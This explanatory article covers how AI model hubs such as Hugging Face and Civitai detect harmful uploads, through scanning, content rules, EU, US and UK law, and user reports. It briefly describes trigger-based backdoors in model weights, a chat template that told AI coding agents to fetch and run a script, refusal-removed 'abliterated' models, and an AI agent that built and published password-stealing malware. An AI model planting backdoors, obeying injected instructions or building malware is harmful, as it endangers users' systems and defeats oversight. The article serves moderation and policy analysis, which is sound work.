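# How AI model hubs vet uploaded models and datasets: proactive detection and user reports

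## What model hubs host and how an upload can be harmful

A model hub is a website where people upload, share and download AI models and datasets. The largest is Hugging Face, a company founded in New York in 2016 that originally made chatbots. Anyone with an account can publish there, from doctoral students to the biggest laboratories. Some uploads break the law or the hub's own rules. A hub can find these through proactive vetting, which means checks it makes on its own initiative before or after publication, or through user reports, which are complaints from users, victims, journalists or researchers.

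### What a hub stores

People upload files to a repository, which Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes as a version-controlled folder that can hold all of a project's files. An artifact is anything uploaded as a unit, such as a model or a dataset.

A full model consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, along with a few configuration files and sometimes program code. Few uploaders train a model from scratch. Most start with a base model that someone else has released and make a derivative by fine-tuning it on new examples, merging it with another model, compressing it or editing it.

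Many derivatives are much smaller than a full model. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of weight changes that a user adds to a base model to give it a new subject, style or behaviour. It does nothing by itself. A beginners' guide, *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), contrasts it with a merged model, which combines the base model and adapter in one download. Anyone who publishes only the adapter has to state exactly which base model it fits.

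Datasets are collections of text, images or sound for training and testing models. A model card is a model's description page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should describe the model's intended uses, limits, training data and test results, and a machine-readable header has fields for the base model and the datasets. The uploader fills in the card, but Hugging Face's *Building a model card* says that publishing a model doesn't require one. What the uploader writes may not match the weights.

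Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, which are interactive demos that run a model in the browser. Visitors don't need to install software, own a powerful computer or know what model weights are. This makes Spaces useful for teaching, but it also lets people use harmful models they could not have installed themselves.

Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models, nearly a million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the research group AI Forensics. It had hosted some 300,000 models in August 2023 (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*) and 2.1 million in January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*). The growth from January to July works out at more than 4,000 models a day, and Siddiq and colleagues consider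 manual review impractical at that rate.

Counts of the rest vary. Hugging Face now advertises over 3 million models, 1 million datasets and 2 million Spaces. The chip company Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, and its chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, credited the site with 18 million users but only 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. (The sale has not gone through; EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) has the expected date in its title.)

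Another hub, Civitai, specialises in image generation, and its users share altered versions of models such as Stable Diffusion. ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, is a general hub like Hugging Face. Microsoft's GitHub is a much older site for sharing program code, but people also keep models and datasets on it. Gorwa and Veale count a site as a hub if outsiders can upload models to it. Midjourney, a well-known image generator, doesn't qualify because customers can use its models but can't add their own.

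### Four kinds of harmful upload

Harmful uploads differ in what does the damage, and that settles where a hub has to look for it.

Some files harm the computers of people who download them. Certain model formats can carry code that runs as soon as a user loads the model. On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found a supposed small language model on Hugging Face whose files were a program for stealing passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). An AI agent had built and published it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog saw no sign of a real victim. A scanner can look for this kind of malware in the files without running the model, but the model's description is little help because the uploader wants it to look ordinary.

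A backdoor is harder to detect. It is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as a particular phrase. For example, a coding assistant might write secure programs until a request contains one odd string of characters, and then add a security hole. Its file contains numbers like any other model's, its model card looks normal, and it passes ordinary tests. Examining the weights might reveal the backdoor, but otherwise the harm shows only in the output, when someone supplies the trigger.

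Malicious models recently found on Hugging Face look similar from the user's side but are easier to catch. Düzgün's *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (November 2026) reported five malicious language models with a total of 2,428 downloads. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that in three of the five, a common way of opening a question triggered an instruction telling AI coding agents to fetch and run a script. The instruction was in the chat template, a short script that the user's software applies to every prompt. An inspector can read the template because it is text, whereas a backdoor in the weights has no such text to inspect.

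Other models are harmful because they do what their descriptions say. A tailored model is one made or advertised for a forbidden use. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) collected 23,947 tailored image generators uploaded to eight hubs between October 2022 and May 2026. Civitai had 10,678 of them, Hugging Face 621 and ModelScope 20. All but 1,141 were LoRA adapters. One was built to produce pictures of a social-media personality and, according to its description, was trained on images from that person's own accounts. Fifteen more targeted named content creators in the same way.

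These models also have triggers, but the makers of 77% of those in the collection disclosed the words that produce the special subject or style. A user needs those words to get what the model offers, whereas a backdoor depends on the victim not knowing its trigger.

In their total of 23,947, Wang and colleagues counted a model as harmful if the rules of at least one of seven hubs prohibit or restrict it, so many of the models break no rule of the hub that hosts them. They also counted each version of a model, and each copy on another hub, separately.

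A tailored model's description is often better evidence of what it was made for than the pictures it produces. Wang and colleagues gave harmful prompts to 170 tailored models and to 18 of the base models behind them, and had another AI model score the pictures for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The tailored models averaged 3.42 on prompts for their own speciality, or 3.49 with the trigger word added. The base models, which were not built to produce harmful pictures, averaged 3.07. The difference is real, but a moderator who saw only the pictures would have trouble telling which model was made for abuse.

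Finally, a dataset can itself be illegal. The clearest example is an image collection that includes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is a crime to possess in most countries, regardless of what anyone trains on it. The harm is in the file itself, so a person who opened such an image would recognize it immediately, but it may be very hard to find in a collection of millions.

Other datasets are harder to judge. Wang and colleagues found 26 models on Hugging Face whose cards named their training data, 22 datasets in all. Seven of the datasets were mainly sexually explicit, which is not in itself illegal, and three were for making deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or recordings of real people. Whether a set of photographs of real people is lawful can depend on whether those people agreed to it, which they know but a reviewer can't tell from the photographs.

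### Why a model is harder to moderate than a photograph

A moderator can see all of a photograph by opening it, but can check a model only by trying prompts, and the number of possible outputs is unlimited. A model can also do harm on a larger scale than a single image, which may distress the people who come across it, because an automated system can use the model to keep generating new images.

Gorwa and Veale trace the difficulty to a double nature: a model contains content, and it is also an open-ended tool.

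One reason models contain content is that they memorise some of their training data. Researchers test for this by giving a language model the opening of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continues with the original words. By this measure, GPT-J, an open model from 2021, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Gorwa and Veale argue that if a simple prompt can make a model reproduce an illegal or copyrighted text, hosting the model is functionally the same as hosting the text. They compare the model to a compressed file, whose host would not be excused just because users have to unpack it.

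They call a subtler problem "semantic reconstruction", in which a model produces offending content that was not itself in the training data. The model may imitate a person's voice saying things they never said, or combine facts from scattered sources into an intrusive biography. Hubs often have none of the training data, and even a hub that had all of it could search every item and find nothing wrong.

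When a model can be used as a tool for harm, it raises the question of whether the uploader's or the user's conduct is at issue. In 2022, a machine-learning researcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a message board notorious for hate speech. He uploaded the model to Hugging Face and ran a chatbot built on it that posted over 30,000 times on the same board. Hugging Face eventually blocked access to the model. One user objected that "a model is a tool", which has some merit because the same file could be used to study how to detect abusive speech.

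The debate has since shifted to abliterated models, which are language models whose weights someone has edited to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed, according to the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. The developer of one removal program told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, replied in effect that criminals who can remove safeguards themselves are a smaller problem than a site that gives everyone the finished model. Both may be right, because a missing safeguard does not show what the uploader intended but makes every later misuse easier.

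Gorwa and Veale suggest that a hub could judge a model by its intended, realised or potential use. The hub can take the intended use from the model card or infer it from the title. Under realised use, the hub acts once it knows of actual misuse, whatever the developer had in mind. Potential use covers what the model could do and how bad that would be. Gorwa and Veale liken these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. They think intended use is by far the easiest for a hub to assess, because the others require foresight or monitoring of the outside world.

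People may try to use a Space for harmful purposes even when its intended use is harmless, as an experiment by Bouchaud and Semenzin shows. They put up image-editing Spaces with no hint of adult content, so a moderator judging intended use would have found nothing wrong. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they logged 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were for undressing or otherwise sexualising the person in the uploaded image. An AI model sorted the requests, with manual checks on a subset, and it is not known how many of the images showed real people.

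Judging by potential use has the opposite fault. Bouchaud and Semenzin also asked nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces, in one plain sentence, to undress a computer-generated person, and seven did. A hub that banned models for what they could do would lose most of the leading image editors and the users who restore old photographs with them. Realised use is the fairest test of the three, but it comes after the damage, and the misuse often happens on private computers, where the hub cannot see it and depends on reports.

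### How to measure a check

Any check on uploads will miss some violations and flag some files that break no rules. Precision is the share of flagged uploads that are violations, and recall is the share of violations that get flagged. Both are hard to interpret without the base rate, which is the share of all uploads that are violations.

Suppose a hub receives 100,000 uploads, of which 100 are violations, a base rate of 0.1%. A check flags 90 of the 100, so its recall is 90%. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless uploads, which is 999. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged uploads are violations, so the check's precision is about 8%, and staff must review about twelve flagged uploads to find one violation. If the same check were run on 1,000 uploads of which half were violations, it would flag 450 violations and only 5 harmless uploads, for a precision of about 99%.

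Wang and colleagues used an AI classifier to read model descriptions. It had a precision of 88% and a recall of 94% against human judgement on a sample of 500 models. But the sample came from a pool they had gathered by searching for suspicious words, and the classifier judged 83% of that pool harmful. Its precision would almost certainly be lower across a whole hub. The recall figure also overstates the classifier's performance, because the search would have missed harmful models with innocent descriptions.

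Malicious files can be very rare. Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face to find those five models, or about 1.5 per million. The true rate may be higher, because a scan detects only the kinds of threats it was built to detect. At the observed rate, a scanner that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless repositories would raise about 327 false alarms alongside five correct ones.

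On a working hub, recall is harder to measure than precision. Staff can measure precision by inspecting the uploads the check flagged, but to measure recall they need to know which malicious uploads it missed. The standard method is to label a random sample of all uploads by hand, but at a rate of 1.5 malicious models per million, a sample of 100,000 would most likely contain none.

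## Deciding what is forbidden: hub rules and the law

Measuring a check's precision or recall requires first deciding what counts as a violation, and hubs decide this differently. Wang and colleagues labelled 17,499 of their 23,947 tailored image generators as offering sexualised poses, camera angles or props. Only three of the seven hubs whose rules they compared restrict such features. On the other four, flagging a model for its poses alone would be a false alarm.

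Reviewers also have to be able to apply the rule. A ban on "harmful models" is little help to a reviewer who has a file of model weights, a page of description and a few minutes. Most hub rules are more specific and depend on what the maker designed a model for, how the uploader advertises it, or what it can do.

### Design, advertising or capability

A design rule forbids models made for a bad purpose but allows general tools that some people misuse. A hub with this rule keeps a photo editor but removes a model trained to undress people in photos, even if the model's page is blank.

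A model's purpose is hard to prove. A reviewer has to infer it from the training data (if the uploader disclosed any), the changes to the base model and the account's other posts. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a video model whose file name didn't mention pornography, but which was in a directory with many models clearly meant for it. The directory is good evidence of the model's purpose, but a reviewer who opened only that file would have missed it. A rule based on what a model was designed to do can also catch legitimate research, such as training a model to write hateful posts in order to build a better detector.

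An advertising rule is much easier to apply, because the evidence is on the model's page. When Wang and colleagues had two people sort models by the harmful services they offered, they agreed about 94% of the time. The rule catches the models that are easiest for would-be abusers to find. It misses the same file if the description is innocent or missing, and it wrongly catches models with exaggerated descriptions, such as one whose uploader calls it uncensored when it behaves just like its base model.

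GitHub combines the two. It bans AI projects built for making CSAM, violent extremist propaganda or non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), and also projects that promote or "suggest in any way" such a use. NCII means intimate pictures, real or generated, of an identifiable person who did not consent to them. Reviewers look at a project in context, including how its makers have configured and marketed it. The policy therefore covers a tool built for abuse, even if its page doesn't mention abuse, as well as a general tool that someone promotes for it. But "suggest in any way" is so broad that much depends on the reviewer.

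A capability rule applies regardless of what the uploader intended or how they described the model. It would catch a mislabelled model but also, as the AI Forensics test showed, most of the leading image editors. It also needs a threshold, because a language model that produces working malware once in a thousand attempts has the capability in some sense, as does one that produces it every time. Checking a model against the rule means running it, which takes far more work than reading its page.

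### Hugging Face's content policy

Hugging Face mixes these rules together. Its policy is dated 10 April 2025, and ConductAtlas, an independent archive of companies' terms, had recorded no change as of its last capture in October 2026.

The clearest design rule is about computer security. The policy, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices". The next clause bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". That clause fits a file containing a virus well enough, but it is hard to apply to a language model, which produces nothing until a user prompts it. It could cover any competent coding model unless it is read narrowly, in which case it adds little to the previous clause.

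ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes the rules on people, which forbid any sexual content involving minors and sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent". They also forbid terrorist content, harassment, publishing someone's private information and infringing intellectual property.

Most of this wording suits images better than models. A LoRA adapter that reproduces an actress's face is not itself sexual content. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* points out that such models need not be used unlawfully and make sexual images only if a user chooses to. Transformer, however, treats models explicitly made for pornographic images of celebrities as clear violations of the same sentence. The two readings are compatible if the policy depends on a model's purpose,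 but then a reviewer has to establish the purpose of each likeness model, and thousands of them have nothing on their pages that shows it.

One clause does address capability. Before uploading, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this a duty on Australian users, so it probably doesn't bind everyone. The clause also requires precautions but doesn't ban every model with the capability.

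Beyond its specific rules, Hugging Face reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, and ConductAtlas quotes its promise to "hold consent as a core value" when it does. This emphasis on consent goes back to Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which explained that the law on people's rights over their work, image and privacy was still developing and that consent offered a way to avoid harm in the meantime. Consent is a sensible principle for likeness models, but it doesn't help with a language model that writes ransomware, because no particular person's consent is at issue.

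### Where seven hubs disagree

Wang and colleagues condensed the policies of seven hubs into 10 categories and 17 subcategories of harmful service. In the table below, "yes" means that a hub prohibits or restricts the subcategory. The last column gives the number of tailored models the researchers found in each subcategory, and one model can fall into several.

| Service | Civitai | Hugging Face | LiblibAI | ModelScope | SeaArt | Shakker | TensorArt | Models |
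|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minors in sexual contexts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 1,105 |
| Coercive or illegal sexual acts | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 949 |
| Explicit anatomy and fetishes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 9,623 |
| Sexualised poses, angles, props | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 17,499 |
| Realistic-style sexual content | – | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | 5,934 |
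| Real people's likenesses, deepfakes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 935 |
| Death and injuries | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – | 128 |
| Cruel violence and abuse | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – | 731 |
| Horror and terror | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – | 197 |
| Hate, harassment, extremism | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Illegal drugs, regulated goods | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | 14 |
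| Intimidating criminal conduct | yes | yes | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | 46 |
| Self-harm, dangerous behaviour | yes | – | yes | – | yes | – | – | 18 |
| Political misinformation | – | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 20 |
| Health and medical information | – | – | – | – | yes | – | – | 4 |
| Intellectual property infringement | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 9,065 |
| Spam and deception | – | – | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | 58 |

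Real people's likenesses, hate and intellectual property are the only subjects on which all seven hubs have rules. LiblibAI and SeaArt restrict 16 of the 17 subcategories, Civitai 10, ModelScope 9, Hugging Face 8, and Shakker and TensorArt 7 each. The largest disagreement in practice is over sexual content involving adults, which accounts for most of the models. A model that generates realistic nudes of no specific person breaks ModelScope's rules but none of those listed at Hugging Face.

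In the table, a "yes" can mean a total ban or a milder restriction, and a dash doesn't necessarily mean that a hub allows the content. Shakker and TensorArt have dashes for minors in sexual contexts, but such material is illegal in most countries whether or not a hub mentions it. Hugging Face has dashes for political misinformation and for spam and deception, yet 404 Media quotes a clause of its policy against "intentionally deceptive Content" that names disinformation, phishing and scams. The two experts who sorted the provisions agreed closely, so this mismatch probably reflects how specific a provision had to be before they counted it.

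Differences between hubs matter because uploads can move from one to another. Civitai tightened its rules on 23 April 2025. The next day, a large batch of its tailored models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content policy. The number of new tailored models on Civitai itself hardly changed, with 451 in April and 446 in May. This suggests that a stricter policy at one hub had little effect on what people could download, though the timing doesn't prove that the new rules caused the move.

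### Abliterated models

Abliterated language models, of which Hugging Face hosts thousands, are the hardest case for all three rules. Such a model answers everything its base model would decline, including both questions about malware and harmless questions that merely sound dangerous.

In early October, according to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face removed one of them, a version of the open-weight language model GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber use. It left up other models from the same uploader, including another abliterated GLM-5.3 that users can download once they accept certain conditions. It also left up a GLM-5.3 derivative from a different account. That model's page describes it as built for offensive cybersecurity, and its creators claim that it produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that record what a victim types) in tests. Hugging Face did not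 answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

An advertising rule would explain part of this, since the removed model was advertised for a forbidden use and the same uploader's other models were advertised only as unrestricted. It wouldn't explain the derivative from the other account, which was advertised just as plainly for the same use. Perhaps nobody had reported the derivative, or a reviewer saw it and decided differently. Without a published reason, an uploader can't tell exactly what is allowed.

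Critics think the rules allow too much. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November that open models are nearly as good as the best closed ones and that anyone can now have that capability "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". He called abliterated models "certainly problematic". Some evidence supports this concern. In September the AI company Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 developed exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

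On the other side, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship" and denies that an abliterated model is necessarily meant for wrongdoing. These models can have lawful users, including people who defend computer networks. They write attack code to test their own systems, and a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use to them. In 2024, the researcher Andrew Arditi and his colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

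Weidmann is right that removing refusals is weak evidence of a design for cyberattacks, so Hugging Face's "designed to" clause, as written, doesn't cover every model with its refusals removed. But the critics' argument doesn't depend on the maker's purpose. If they are right about the danger, a hub would need a different rule. A rule based on capability alone would be a poor one because it would also forbid the original GLM-5.3. A narrower rule could forbid models that combine a measured dangerous capability with deliberately removed safeguards. It would require testing each base model, but not each of its thousands of derivatives.

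### European Union law

A hub's rules can be stricter than the law but not looser. In the EU, the main law on hosting is the Digital Services Act of 2022. Under Article 6, a host is not liable for illegal material its users store as long as it doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it does. Article 16 requires hosts to let anyone notify them of illegal material. A notice gives the host knowledge of the material if it is precise enough for a careful host to recognise that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination.

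That test is easy to meet for an illegal photograph in a dataset but harder for a model. A victim who writes that a certain adapter produces nude pictures of her has identified the file, but the hub may have to run the adapter, or find out how its maker trained it, to confirm her claim.

Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store. Hosts might then prefer not to look, since knowing about illegal content can make them liable. Article 7 reduces that incentive because a host does not lose its protection from liability merely for investigating voluntarily and in good faith, though it must still act on what it finds. These checks may involve personal data. The EDPB (2026), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, reported that respondents to a consultation welcomed its view that a host's "legitimate interest" can justify such checks under privacy law.

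The Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for removal. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) object to this, to a system that leaves victims to find and report the material themselves, and to the Act's strongest duties applying only to the largest platforms. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found deepfake pornography linked to 50 of them, 46 of whom were women. The largest platforms are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Nvidia said Hugging Face had 18 million users worldwide, although the Act counts visitors as well as account holders.

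The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate CSAM or realistic intimate material of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

For providers, meaning those who develop a system and put it on the market, the ban covers systems intended to produce such material. It also covers systems for which the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. An image editor that could undress people may therefore stay on the market if its provider has, for example, cleaned the training data, trained it to refuse, filtered its outputs or set up a way to report misuse. The measures have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get round them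 "without significant technical modification". That seems to mean that the original developer is not responsible for what everyone who retrains the weights does, though providers are also expected to take reasonable corrective measures after reported misuse, taking into account whether the release was open-source.

It is much less clear that the ban applies to hubs. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new form of Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system. The Act defines placing on the market as making a system available for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. If anyone does that, it is the uploader, and a hobbyist who gives away an adapter might argue that there was no commercial activity. A company that only passes on someone else's system is a distributor, and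 Article 5 does not list distribution.

The ban also covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as only one component of a system, which also needs something like a user interface. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a commentary for the Swedish site Femte juli, concludes that someone who modifies a general model and supplies a finished system for the forbidden purpose may fall under the ban, but that distributing weights alone may not. The Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't apply to prohibited practices. Spaces are more exposed to the ban than weights, since a Space has an interface and runs on the hub's computers, but the provider is still arguably the person who built the Space rather than the hub.

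The ban may matter to hubs mainly through the older Digital Services Act, which defines illegal content broadly enough to include information that is unlawful because of the activity it relates to. If an uploader breaks the AI Act by publishing a nudification tool, the upload is probably illegal content, and a hub that receives a good enough notice has to act. Shultz and colleagues want more certainty and ask for the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

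So far regulators have concentrated on other companies. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the day the ban began to apply, but not to any model hub. But Hugging Face had come to the Commission's attention in July. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that after the AI Forensics findings, Sarah El Haïry, France's High Commissioner for Children, referred the matter to the Commission, to Pharos, the French police service for reports of illegal online content, and to Arcom, the French media regulator. A referral asks an authority to look into something and does not establish that anyone broke the law.

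### United States law

American law gives hubs more freedom. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A hub can therefore usually leave a harmful model up without being liable to the people the model harms, or take it down without being liable to the uploader. The protection doesn't extend to federal criminal law or intellectual property. It is also uncertain how Section 230 applies to a picture that a Space generates on the hub's own machines, because who provided the picture is debatable.

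CSAM is subject to stricter rules. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, a service that learns of apparent CSAM must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but the same section states that services don't have to search for it. An American hub that never scans its datasets breaks no reporting duty by its ignorance. One that scans and finds an illegal image must report it. The duty clearly applies to an image in a dataset or on a model card. Whether it applies to weights that could generate such images is doubtful, since the underlying offences concern visual depictions. (The definition does include stored data "capable of conversion into a visual image", which a prosecutor might try to stretch to a model that had memorised one.)

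The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to knowingly publish NCII, including AI-generated images. It also requires platforms that mainly carry users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Act covers images but not models. If an uploader illustrates a deepfake adapter with a sample nude of a real woman, she can have the sample removed, but the Act gives her no right to have the adapter removed, so users can keep making new images of her with it.

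### United Kingdom law

British law has gone further towards criminalising the tool itself. In its 2025 Crime and Policing Bill, the government proposed making it a crime to possess, make or supply an AI image generator made or adapted for producing CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. A general image generator would not be covered, even if someone could misuse it, because it was not made or adapted for that purpose. It is unclear whether the offence was in force by December 2026.

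For pictures of adults, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives police guidance on new offences covering nudification tools. These offences add to an older law about the images themselves. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a survey for the Northern Ireland Assembly, explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence in England and Wales to make or request an intimate image of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. That offence applies to the person who makes or requests the image, not to the supplier of the model.

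Shultz and colleagues report that Britain, like the United States, now requires platforms to remove AI-generated NCII within 48 hours. The Online Safety Act 2023 also requires services that carry users' content to assess the risk of illegal material and take proportionate steps against it, without waiting for complaints. Codes of practice from the regulator Ofcom recommend that some services, including file-sharing sites at high risk of carrying CSAM, compare uploads with lists of known abuse images. This method can find known photographs in a dataset, but it doesn't work on models.

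## How user reports work and what they miss

User reports may alert a hub to a model that it can't match against a list of known abuse material. Hugging Face relies heavily on these reports for its moderation decisions, according to Wang and colleagues. The site accepts reports in several ways, and the most visible one makes the complaint public.

### Filing a report on Hugging Face

To report a model, dataset or Space, a user opens the three-dot menu on its page, clicks "Report the repository", picks a reason and writes a description. The help page, Hugging Face's *Moderation*, lists four reasons: an ethical issue, a legal issue, not working, and other. A complaint about a corrupted file therefore goes through the same form as one about child abuse. (The wording may vary, since at least one report on the site has the title "Illegal or restricted content", which is not on the list.)

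Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) says users must be logged in to use the reporting form. A woman who finds a model of her own face on the site therefore needs an account there before she can use the form.

Submitting the form opens a public discussion on the repository's community tab. Hugging Face asks reporters to give as much context as they can, and asks owners to make reasonable efforts to deal with the complaint. When it announced its community policy in 2023, Hugging Face said it wanted users and owners to resolve conflicts together and would intervene "only when necessary". This suits owners who have made an honest mistake. A researcher who left people's phone numbers in a dataset, for example, would be glad to know and could fix it the same day. The approach is less suited to someone who built a model to undress people, because they already know what it does.

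User reports must also follow the site's content policy, according to ConductAtlas' *Reports are subject to Content Policy* (2026). A user who pastes an offending picture into a report as evidence may therefore break the same rule as the person who uploaded it.

The form for reporting a deepfake model starts a public thread, but complaints about comments go to Hugging Face's moderation team, and the help page mentions no public discussion of them. The reporter can block the comment's author at the same time.

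People can report models privately too, although the help page doesn't mention it. In July 2025 a Hugging Face spokesperson told Transformer that people could email specifics to safety@huggingface.co. Copyright owners have a separate address for takedown notices. An uploader can contest a takedown notice, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* quotes the rule that the claimant then has 14 US business days to take legal action. Victims of deepfakes often can't use the copyright process, because the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to whoever took it.

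Hugging Face has published little about what happens after a report. Its 2023 newsletter listed four measures it considers when the community flags a model as high-risk. Hugging Face can show the model less prominently, ask the owner to gate it (require users to get permission or accept conditions before downloading), ask the owner to make it private, or disable access. Its policy also allows it to suspend or close accounts. None of these documents sets a deadline for reviewing a report.

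In *Illegal or restricted content*, an exchange on the site, a staff member called no-mad told the owner of a Space that someone had reported it privately and that its gallery contained material that broke the content policy. Staff had taken the page down but left the owner able to edit it. The owner deleted the gallery, and no-mad restored the Space. The report led to a proportionate outcome, but the case was easy because staff could confirm the complaint by looking at the gallery, whereas they can't confirm a complaint about an adapter by opening the file.

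### Civitai's procedure and the missing figures

Civitai sends user reports to its moderators and doesn't open a public discussion. Its report form has separate options for unlabeled adult material, breaches of the terms of service, and artists' claims that a model uses their work. People can also ask Civitai to remove content that depicts them.

Each hub's rules also determine what a person reporting a model must show. Civitai had banned all deepfake models by July 2025, so a woman who reports one only has to show that it reproduces her likeness. On Hugging Face, she may also have to show that its purpose is sexual.

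Civitai has also responded to complaints made outside its reporting form. After journalists found its users generating images that "could be categorized as child pornography", Civitai introduced new moderation methods within days, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. OctoML, which did business with Civitai, first added a filter against sexually explicit images and then ended the business relationship.

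It is hard to tell how well either hub handles ordinary reports. Civitai has promised to publish a report every three months on its progress in preventing sexual harm to children, but that is not a commitment to publish response times. GitHub publishes counts of takedown notices, which mostly concern copyright in software. In the EU, hosts must publish the number of notices they receive, according to the European Commission's *DSA brings transparency*, and the Digital Services Act also requires the median time they take to act. The deadline for the first reports in a standard format was in late February, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) noted. Hugging Face does not appear to have published one. (The Act exempts small companies, but Hugging Face is probably too large to qualify.)

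Social media companies publish more enforcement data than model hubs do. Snap, which runs Snapchat, took action 10,468,568 times in the second half of 2025 and gives a median turnaround time for each type of violation. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes a "proactive rate", which is the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. If Meta removes 100 posts and found 90 of them itself, the rate is 90%. The rate would still be 90% if another thousand violating posts had gone undetected, so it doesn't measure recall. But for a model hub it would at least show how much detection depends on users.

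In a letter of 30 July from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Wood Hassan asked Hugging Face how many Spaces and other tools capable of making NCII it had identified, and how many it had removed or otherwise acted against. She also asked how a person could notify the company that someone had used a tool on the site to make such images of them, which suggests that the answer wasn't obvious from the website. She requested a reply by 20 August. WIRED, whose reporting prompted the letter, had asked the company numerous questions about its moderation and received no response.

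### What a reporter knows that a reviewer doesn't

The most valuable information a user report can supply is whether someone consented. Suppose an uploader publishes an adapter that reproduces a particular woman's face. She may have commissioned it for her own work, or a former partner may have trained it on her holiday photographs. The two files could be almost identical, so a reviewer couldn't determine which one they had by testing it, but the woman could easily tell them.

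A report can also establish who a model depicts. Reviewers will recognise a film star, but they cannot recognise a student or a colleague of the uploader's. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study of downloadable deepfake models on Hugging Face and Civitai, found that some depicted Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. A hub would need somebody who knows such a person to report that the face is real. It also has to check that the report is true, which may mean asking a victim for proof of identity.

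Finally, people see misuse in places that a hub doesn't monitor. The chatbot built on hateful posts caused harm on a message board, where readers could notice it. Teachers, police officers and security companies may also see what a model does after someone has downloaded it. When a general model looks harmless, their reports may be the only sign of a problem.

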